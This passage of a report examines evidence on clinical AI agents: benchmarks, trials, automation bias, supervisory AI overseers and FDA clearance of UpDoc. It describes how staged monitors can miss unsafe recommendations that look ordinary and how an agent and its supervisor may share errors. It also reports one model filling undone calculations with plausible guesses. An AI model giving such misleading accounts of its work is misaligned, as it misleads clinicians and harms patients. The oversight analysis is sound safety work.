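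Scores varied widely by type of task. Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten tasks that involved finding tumour tissue on a slide, but no agent passed more than three of ten on CT scans or two of ten on MRI. Each agent attempted each of the 75 tasks only once, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to separate the top three. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also dropped any category in which every agent passed every task, so the 57.3% is a score on tasks selected for difficulty, not the share of a hospital's work that an agent could do.

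### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the agent works on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care. This exposes the agent to the missing results, odd abbreviations and late entries that test designers remove, without putting patients at risk. Fan and colleagues recommend shadow deployment before clinical use and say it remains uncommon.

Shadow deployment suits a prediction model better than an agent. Researchers can check a hidden prediction about readmission after 30 days. But suppose a hidden agent would have raised the dose of a heart drug on Monday and the doctor left it unchanged. Thursday's blood pressure then reflects the doctor's decision, so nobody can tell what the agent's choice would have done or how the agent would have responded to the result. Shadow deployment can test each decision in the patient's actual situation, but it can't test a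 month of care that follows the agent's decisions. It also can't show how staff would react to the agent's advice.

### Studies in which a system advised

Prospective trials can answer those questions. Most of the relevant ones have tested software that gives advice and leaves the action to a clinician.

One of the largest studies took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool that checks their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The reviewers worked from written records, so better note-taking may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.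 The result supports using software as a second check on a clinician's decisions, but the study didn't test software that makes the decisions itself.

Access to a language model doesn't always improve a doctor's work. Fan and colleagues cite two randomised trials that gave physicians this access. It improved their decisions about managing patients but made no significant difference to diagnosis. In the diagnosis trial, 50 physicians worked on six written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial dates from 2024 and involved no real patients, but it shows that researchers need to measure the doctor and the software together, because neither one's score alone predicts how well they perform together.

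### Studies in which a system acted

There is much less evidence about systems that act. The clearest precedent, which is older and narrower than any agent, is software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease in primary care without a specialist. Researchers tested it prospectively in 2018. Because it performs one fixed task, they could examine nearly everything it does.

Neither telephone follow-up study described earlier tested whether software can safely change treatment. Utah has allowed an agent to renew prescriptions, and a later section reports the results.

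Agents already do administrative work at scale. Many US insurers require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and Cohere Health sells software that handles these requests. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) cite company figures that the software handles more than 12 million requests a year and approves 90% of them automatically. They call for an independent audit of such figures. An approval rate also doesn't show what happened to the patients, including those whose requests were not approved automatically.

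### What the published evidence covers

Xu, Ko and Kvedar applied a four-grade scale to the evidence for 29 agents used or proposed in medicine. The lowest grade means no peer-reviewed evaluation exists, and the second covers early tests, including simulations. The third requires a prospective study of the agent's effect on clinical work. The highest requires a randomised or similarly controlled trial with results that matter to patients.

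Twenty of the 29 agents received the lowest grade, nine received the next, and none received either of the top two. The grading was, if anything, generous, because two of the nine were graded on observational claims from vendors or the press. AMIE's randomised study counted as a simulation because its patients were actors. The searches ended in October 2025, so the map doesn't cover the past year's work. It also mixes clinical products with billing assistants and drug-discovery systems.

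In a broader review, Fan and colleagues found 557 studies of medical agents in a search that ran to July 2026. They concluded that most evaluation still relies on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert assessments. They also cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, of which only 5% used data from real patient care, 95.4% treated accuracy as the main measure, and 4.6% considered deployment.

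Little of this work follows a system after a hospital starts using it, when conditions may change. Xu, Ko and Kvedar give the example of the sepsis warning model discussed in the previous section. Its alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. An agent may change in ways that are harder to detect than a rise in alerts, for instance by checking its work less often while its answers still look normal. To detect this, a hospital would have to run the same cases repeatedly and compare the steps the agent takes, which most monitoring systems are not set up to do.

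### What an average score hides

Two agents can both succeed on 95% of tasks but pose very different risks. One might fail by sending badly formatted orders that the record system rejects, and the other by ordering ten times the right dose. MedAgentBench gives both failures equal weight.

Severe errors may also be too rare to appear in a test. If an agent makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 cases without a dangerous error, that upper limit is 1%. An agent with that error rate could endanger 20 of the 2,000 people on a calling list. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error, and those cases would have to resemble the agent's real patients.

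A single run can also hide inconsistency. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 57.4% of tasks but all three times on only 28%. If each attempt had independently had a 46.3% chance of success, those figures would have been about 85% and 10%. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and consistently unable to do others. It also failed at least once on about half of the tasks it had shown it could do, so a successful demonstration to a hospital's buying committee could easily involve a task that the agent doesn't complete reliably.

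Most of these tests give an agent no credit for stopping and asking for help. When an agent runs out of turns, KlinikeBench prompts it to record a diagnosis, however unsure it is. In a clinic, "I don't know, please see this patient" would often be the best answer. Fan and colleagues describe research in which models kept answering when essential information was missing, and recommend measuring whether an agent hands cases over at the right time.

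HealthAgentBench recorded a failure of this kind. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to answer 51 questions from a database of patient records. It left 24 of the calculations undone and filled the gaps with the most common answers from the worked examples. Opus 5.5 split the same job among several copies of itself and got all 51 right, so this weakness may not last. A hospital still needs to test for it, because staff have no reason to look further when a file has a plausible answer to every question.

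### Comparing agents with ordinary care

Clinicians also miss diagnoses, forget to order tests and give different answers on different days. Requiring an agent to be perfect could leave patients with worse care than the agent would provide. It is fairer to compare agents with clinicians in everyday practice, where they are interrupted but can consult colleagues and reference books.

The benchmarks' headline results rank models against one another, so there is no doctor's score to compare with GPT-5.5's 46% or Claude Opus 5's 29%. A competent doctor might well skip one of four essential questions in a short appointment. The low scores show that agents leave work unfinished by the test's standards, but not that doctors would finish more of it.

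Direct comparisons between AI systems and physicians have had different results depending on the system and the setting. Fan and colleagues cite one evaluation on 2,400 real patient cases in which language models diagnosed significantly less accurately than physicians. They also cite a controlled benchmark in which a newer system outperformed generalist physicians on published cases and emergency admissions. Neither result covers the checks that other staff provide in ordinary care, such as when a pharmacist questions a dose or a nurse notices that a patient looks worse. If an agent takes over a task and those checks disappear, it has to outperform the clinicians and the checks together.

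Sometimes that arrangement is very weak. Without a weekly call from an agent, a heart-failure patient in a county with no cardiologist may get no call until the next appointment. An agent that would be a poor substitute for a specialist could still improve this patient's care, provided that it recognises an emergency and someone answers when it asks for help. The same agent could make care worse in a city hospital where nurses already phone every week. A regulator must choose what to compare an agent with whenever it sets a pass mark. A later section describes the competency tests that the FDA has proposed.

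A trial could settle the question for a particular service by randomly assigning clinics to use the agent or continue their usual follow-up. It would need to measure deaths, hospital admissions and missed emergencies as well as average blood pressure, because an agent could improve the average while failing the few patients who most needed a person.

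## Can people, or other AI systems, supervise an agent's work?

An agent that makes mistakes could still be safe to use if someone reliably caught the mistakes in time. Hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to do this. Clinicians catch some of a model's errors, but in experiments they accept many others, and checking everything takes up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. Developers are therefore designing AI systems to help with the checking, though nobody has yet shown that such a system can supervise a clinical agent in everyday care.

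### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a follow-up agent proposes a higher dose of a heart-failure drug and a doctor clicks "approve". This approval step protects the patient only if the doctor would have refused a bad proposal. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that sets out four conditions for meaningful oversight. The reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice.

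The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists access to the underlying clinical information among its conditions, along with the ability to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. For the heart-failure patient, the reviewer has to open the record and check this week's weight, potassium and kidney function. An agent's summary is a poor substitute, as Ghafouri's wrong-patient orders showed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop."

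If an agent looks after 2,000 patients and proposes one change a week for each, a doctor who spends three minutes on each proposal needs 100 hours a week to review them all. A doctor with four free hours a week has about seven seconds per proposal, which is not enough time to open a patient's record.

Watching the agent as it works is harder still. An agent can make dozens of tool calls during a long task, faster than anyone can read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a supervisor has to keep an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information, which is often more than people can manage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

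Formal authority to reject an agent's work can also have little effect in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the reviewer's willingness to act and the effort and cost of intervening among the things oversight depends on. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a phone call and a written explanation, a tired doctor has a reason to approve. Hospitals may also give the job of checking to someone who can't change the outcome. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test case, found that responsibility, the capacity to verify and authority could be separate. A staff member might notice and report a problem without having any control over the final decision.

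### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that looked for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

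The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups received good advice, so the gap on the other three was probably larger. Because both groups had AI advice, we can't tell from the trial whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without it.

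To work out how often doctors follow bad advice, researchers have to compare them with doctors who never saw it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made this comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but the software hid its suggestions from the doctor in a randomly chosen share of the consultations.

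When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, after adjustment, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors and the model independently making the same mistake. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study suggests overreliance but doesn't establish it. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

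Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

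An explanation from the AI may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly protect them.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined advice that a language model gave to clinicians treating real patients in African primary care. Evaluators judged 115 responses, or 7.8%, to contain potentially harmful recommendations. The clinicians did not act on 48 of these, but they appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly, so they apparently let through at least part of the potentially harmful advice in 58% of these cases.

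Clinicians also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had issued a red alert about a possible mistake. They rated 918 of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Training staff to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice.

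*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's AMIE, gives a more encouraging result. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually identified these errors, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out fabrications that none of them noticed.

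All of these studies tested advice, and most gave the clinician a whole case to think about. Someone approving an agent's order sees the end of a long series of steps and may have to notice something missing, such as a blood test the agent never requested. That seems harder, so people supervising agents may make errors more often than the clinicians in these studies did.

### Whether skills fade

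Supervisors also have to stay good at the work they supervise. The study that raised the most concern about this was on colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the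 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods: those in the later group were, for example, slightly younger and more often male. The fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did not change.

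Three months also seems a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit may be more likely. Zhou cites a study in which people viewing colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over less of the screen when software marked growths.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with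 the software. Their rate after it was removed was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the result for this group is less certain.

The two studies used different measures and different software. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days and may have searched less carefully without it because they were used to its help, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. The results leave it uncertain whether AI weakens this skill. An agent that manages a patient's medicines for months would take away much more of doctors' practice than software that marks a screen, and neither study tested such an agent.

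### What developers and clinicians describe

In 20 interviews, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues heard that systems sold as agentic are rarely allowed to act alone. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous", and another interviewee knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself. Interviewees cited safety, regulation and legal liability as reasons. They reported the most success with paperwork, such as billing and requests for insurers' approval, where an error is less likely to injure someone.

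The interviews also include a case where human review preserves most of the benefit of using AI. An assistant that helps program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to the brain, cuts a clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Another interviewee thought that, for AI in general, "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation."

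The researchers interviewed 20 people, some of whom they found through referrals, and a sample that small can't represent every hospital. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the agent that renews prescriptions in Utah. A later section describes physicians' role in reviewing its decisions.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. Few agents were in use, so the participants mostly described what they expected, and all of them had first heard a standard briefing on the subject. They hoped that agents would take over documentation and scheduling but expected new work checking and correcting the agents, which the researchers call "second-order workload". One nurse worried about never feeling finished, because the agent would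 keep running after the shift ended.

The same nurse described automation bias without using the term, saying that "people stop questioning the system because it usually works." The participants wanted to know why an agent had acted and what they could do if they disagreed. They were more willing to delegate scheduling than clinical decisions that involved uncertainty or risk. Patients seem to want supervision too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

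*Regulating AI Agents* points out that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. This expense is the main argument for having another machine do some of the checking, since it can read every record without getting tired.

### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The US government is funding a supervisor of this kind through ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the heart-failure programme described earlier. A separate AI "overseer" will monitor the patient-facing agents once they are in use. The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, and the agency has committed as much as $33.7 million of that for the first year.

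Three companies are building the agents that patients will talk to. Atman Health combines a voice interface with a decision engine that draws on medical evidence and picks the most useful question to ask next. Tempus AI is extending its patient app, Olivia, to monitor people continuously and run a deeper analysis when something changes. Updoc relies on the clinician-written rules described earlier. All three face the 24-month deadline for applying to the FDA.

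Stanford University is building the supervisor. ARPA-H describes it as a three-stage pipeline that uses more computing power at each stage. ARPA-H gives little detail, but an imagined case shows how the stages could work:

1. Outlier filtering looks for recommendations that are statistically unusual, such as a dose five times higher than similar patients receive.
2. Rule-based screening compares the recommendation with fixed rules. One rule might block a potassium supplement for a patient whose potassium is already high.
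3. A "deep-research auditing agent" investigates further, perhaps by reading the patient's notes and the relevant guideline. It gives reasons for each of its claims in a form that a person can inspect.

The order of the stages saves money, but if only suspicious cases move on to the next stage, an unsafe recommendation that looks ordinary will never reach the auditor. For example, the usual dose of a drug wouldn't be a statistical outlier, but it might be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. If the first stage passes on 90% of unsafe recommendations, the whole system can catch at most 90% of them, however good the auditor is. ARPA-H doesn't say whether the Stanford system will also send some ordinary-looking cases through every stage.

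In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, said that the supervisor would be harder to build than the heart-failure agent. It has to work for any disease so that hospitals can later use it with other agents, but someone will presumably have to write and test new rules for each disease. Warraich also hoped that the supervisor would be open source, which would let outside researchers look for its weaknesses. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, responded to the programme by saying that autonomous AI "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety."

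The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and some rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials in ordinary care. None of this work has produced results yet, so ADVOCATE shows what the government thinks a supervisor should look like but not how well one works. A later section covers the FDA's question about supervisory agents.

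*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents check medical answers in layers, modelled on a hospital's hierarchy, and send harder cases to higher tiers. Its results come only from benchmarks, but it performed better than single agents and conventional oversight methods on five tests of healthcare safety. When doctors gave it feedback, its performance on triage cases rose from 40% to 60%. This is a large improvement, but the system still got four in ten cases wrong with doctors' help, so it is not ready to supervise patient care.

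### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most of an accurate supervisor's alarms can still be false, because unsafe recommendations are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations, 50 of which are unsafe. A supervisor that catches 96% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would catch 48 unsafe recommendations, miss 2, and flag 199 of the 9,950 safe ones. Of its 247 alarms, 48 would be real, or about one in five.

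The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. All of the figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Assumption | Unsafe cases caught | Unsafe cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 48 | 2 | 199 | 19% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.2% of safe cases | 48 | 2 | 20 | 71% |
| Agent makes only 5 unsafe recommendations | About 5 | Almost none | 200 | 2% |
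| Agent and supervisor both misread half of the unsafe cases | 24 | 26 | 199 | 11% |

It may be quite acceptable for only one alarm in five to be real. If a clinician takes five minutes to examine each case, 247 alarms take about 21 hours, whereas all 10,000 recommendations would take 833 hours. The clinician also knows that the flagged cases deserve attention. But after a run of false alarms, the clinician may start to dismiss alarms quickly, including the real ones.

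This problem gets worse as the agent improves. With only five unsafe recommendations in 10,000, about 98% of the alarms are false, even though the supervisor is as accurate as before. A hospital that upgrades its agent may therefore need to adjust the supervisor too, or its staff could learn to ignore the alarms.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

The last row of the table shows a more worrying scenario, in which the agent and the supervisor both misread the same 25 of the 50 unsafe cases. The supervisor catches 24 (96%) of the other 25, so it misses 26 in total instead of 2. Alarms fall only from 247 to 223, so staff would have little reason to suspect a problem.

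An agent and its AI supervisor may make the same errors because they run on the same foundation model, or on models that learned from similar text. They may also read the same faulty record. If a patient's penicillin allergy is missing from the record, even an excellent supervisor will approve the penicillin. Choosing a supervisor from a different company would help with errors that come from the model, but someone would still have to ask the patient to discover the missing allergy.

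A supervisor that relies on the agent's account of a case is especially easy to mislead. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems with several agents. Each agent rarely invented facts when working alone, but once they were connected, the rate of invented facts approached 14% because later agents built on earlier agents' mistakes. A supervisor should therefore retrieve the patient's data independently. Fixed rules also help, because a limit on a drug's dose applies however persuasive the agent's reasoning is.

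Ordinary testing can hide errors that an agent and its supervisor share. To measure a supervisor's catch rate, developers need recommendations they already know are unsafe, and the easiest way to get them is to plant errors in good work, as Ghafouri did. But the agent didn't make these errors, so a similar model may notice them more easily than errors the agent would make naturally. A supervisor could therefore catch 96% of unsafe recommendations in the test but only 48% in the clinic.

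A hospital can look for these errors by having clinicians examine a random sample of the recommendations that the supervisor did not flag. In the example with 26 misses, a sample of 500 has about a 74% chance of including at least one. With 2 misses, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that the clinicians recognise every unsafe recommendation they see. Cusacovich and colleagues' results suggest that they will miss some, since doctors often reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

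### Matching the review to the risk

People and machines have different weaknesses as supervisors, which is a reason to use both, and one trial has tested a combination. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

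The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the note, but it supports using several unrelated models to direct a doctor's attention while leaving the decision to the doctor.

Doctors can't give the same attention to everything, so the amount of review should depend on how much harm an agent's action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The following scheme shows one way to do this for an imagined heart-failure agent.

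| Action | Check before it takes effect | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a routine blood test | Software rules | A clinician samples a few bookings |
| A small dose change within an approved protocol | Software rules and a supervisory agent; a clinician decides any flagged case | A clinician examines a random sample of unflagged cases |
| A large dose change, or starting or stopping a drug | A clinician reads the record and forms a view before seeing the agent's proposal | A nurse or the agent contacts the patient to check for side effects |
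| A patient reports chest pain or thoughts of suicide | The agent passes the call to a person immediately | A supervisory agent searches all calls for emergencies that the first agent missed |

Asking clinicians to form a view before they see the agent's recommendation takes longer, but it makes their review a second opinion. It also gives them regular practice, which may help preserve the skills they need to judge the agent. The extra time would be wasted on a routine booking but seems worthwhile for a drug that could cause serious bleeding.

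The scheme would still save a lot of time. Suppose clinicians must fully review 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations, and staff also examine all 247 alarms and a random sample of 500 unflagged cases. At five minutes each, this takes about 146 hours instead of 833. If the hospital can't provide those hours, it should give the agent fewer patients or fewer powers. Cutting each review to a few seconds would remove most of the protection, even though staff would still be approving recommendations.

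A hospital would also need evidence before relaxing any of these checks. If a doctor approves 999 of every 1,000 proposals, the agent may be very good, or the doctor may have stopped reading them. To check whether the doctor is still reading, the hospital could slip a few deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and count how many the doctor refuses, using software to stop any of these that the doctor approves from reaching the pharmacy.

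## How does the US Food and Drug Administration treat clinical agents?

Hospitals can decide how closely to watch an agent, but some agents need the FDA's permission before any hospital can buy them. The agency has no separate rules for agents and treats them like other software, so an agent is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The most relevant decision so far concerns UpDoc, an insulin app that talks to patients but uses fixed rules to set the dose. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should assess more independent systems, and it has not yet settled on a policy.

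### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, or for general wellness information.

The FDA can therefore treat two agents built on the same foundation model differently. An agent that phones heart-failure patients to book their appointments is probably outside the FDA's authority. If its maker adds a function that tells patients to take more of a diuretic, that function is a medical device.

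Section 520(o) of the Act also excludes software for administrative support, software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle, and some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The last exclusion applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An agent that advises patients directly, or acts before a professional has reviewed its recommendation, is unlikely to qualify for it.

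Many companies keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing only administrative work. Generative AI models produce new text, images or other content, and include the language models inside agents. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and says it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

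General chatbots also fall outside the agency's oversight, even though people ask them medical questions. A company that builds a narrow insulin agent may therefore face months of review, while patients can ask about insulin on a chatbot that no medical regulator has examined. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

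### What 510(k) clearance requires

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Devices in Class III, the highest, generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies. Most Class II devices take an easier route under section 510(k) of the Act, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

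The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ, as long as this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If a product of low or moderate risk has no suitable predicate, its maker can apply through the De Novo route, where the FDA creates a new device category and can attach controls designed for it.

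Because 510(k) review compares a new device with a predicate, a company with a close predicate may not need a clinical trial. This saves time and money but makes the choice of predicate very important. Comparing an agent with an older dose calculator helps reviewers assess its calculations, but it helps much less with assessing conversation, which the older product didn't offer.

### UpDoc

The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as prescription software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about their insulin, following a plan a healthcare provider has set. It has a web portal for the clinician, an app for the patient, and a cloud program with a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service".

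The clinician uses the portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. Suppose a patient's rule is to add two units if her average morning reading over three days is above target. She tells the app her reading, says she took yesterday's insulin and reports no symptoms. The Conversation Service records these answers, the Clinical Service applies the rule, and the app tells her to take 12 units instead of 10. The clinician set the rule in advance but doesn't approve this change.

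According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), a symptom named in the treatment plan may lead to a different dose or lock the system. Any other symptom always locks it, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc does not try to diagnose the symptom. This is a cautious way to handle anything a patient raises outside an agent's task, but it works only if the software recognises that the patient has mentioned a symptom.

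UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier program that calculates insulin doses for the same group of patients. The company listed voice and chat, the use of symptoms and the locking as the main differences. The FDA classified UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, points out in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that this old regulation lacks the detailed controls that often accompany newer categories.

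#### The language model in the record

The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model. The claim that UpDoc has one comes from the company, which issued a press release six months after the clearance announcing the first FDA-cleared software "that uses patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes a language model handling the conversation and a locked algorithm setting the dose, the same division of labour that the FDA's documents suggest.

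A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, gave a different account in September 2026, telling MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a generative one. Both statements could be true if the FDA counts only the dose calculation as the regulated function and treats the conversation as a way of entering data. The company may instead have been referring to a later clearance that had not yet appeared in the FDA's database, a possibility Innolitics raised when the press release came out.

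#### The evidence

The FDA summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The evidence it describes consists of usability studies and software documentation. In the usability studies, patients and clinicians showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. The company's software documentation included a risk analysis, cybersecurity information and software test results, at the level of detail the FDA requires when a fault could seriously harm a patient.

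The public summary doesn't include the number of participants or any error rates. The most important missing figure is how often the software records a fact wrongly during the conversation. A fixed rule will never invent a dose, but it will calculate the wrong one if the patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. Innolitics also says that the main risk of the language model in such a design is that it will extract or pass on the wrong facts.

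UpDoc's founders had tested an earlier version on patients in a randomised trial at Stanford, which ran from March 2021 to December 2022 and used a voice assistant to manage insulin prescriptions. The trial ended before GPT-4 was released, so it can't show how well a newer language model handles conversations with patients.

A 510(k) application can include a clinical study. SmartAdjust automates insulin delivery from a pump, and when its maker sought clearance for patients with type 2 diabetes, the FDA reviewed a study in which 289 adults used it for 13 weeks. UpDoc's users, by contrast, still inject themselves and can question an odd instruction. That difference may justify asking for less evidence about UpDoc, but the protection depends on whether patients would notice a wrong dose.

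#### Changes approved in advance

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. This is a list of future changes that the agency approves in advance, with the tests that each must pass. Under section 515C of the Act, a company can make the listed changes without a new application. The summary refers to six categories of change but lists five:

- default values and definitions, including the target glucose range and the highest dose that a clinician can configure
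- references to new insulin products
- new dosing features, such as counting the carbohydrates in a meal
- the design of the app and portal, including new languages
- new ways to enter data, such as importing readings from another app

Every change must pass all automated tests and keep the dosing "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. Imported data must exactly match what the patient would have typed, and UpDoc must tell users what it has changed.

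Some of these changes look larger than the plan implies. It treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as a user interface improvement, but a system that understands spoken numbers well in English may understand them badly in Mandarin. Counting carbohydrates adds a new calculation that could go wrong, and it isn't clear how UpDoc could add it without altering "core clinical decision-making", which the plan forbids.

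Replacing the language model is not on the list. Under the FDA's clearance letter, UpDoc must apply again for a change outside the plan if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is the usual test. UpDoc makes that judgement first, so the public may not learn of a new model if the company decides that it makes no significant difference.

#### How far the precedent goes

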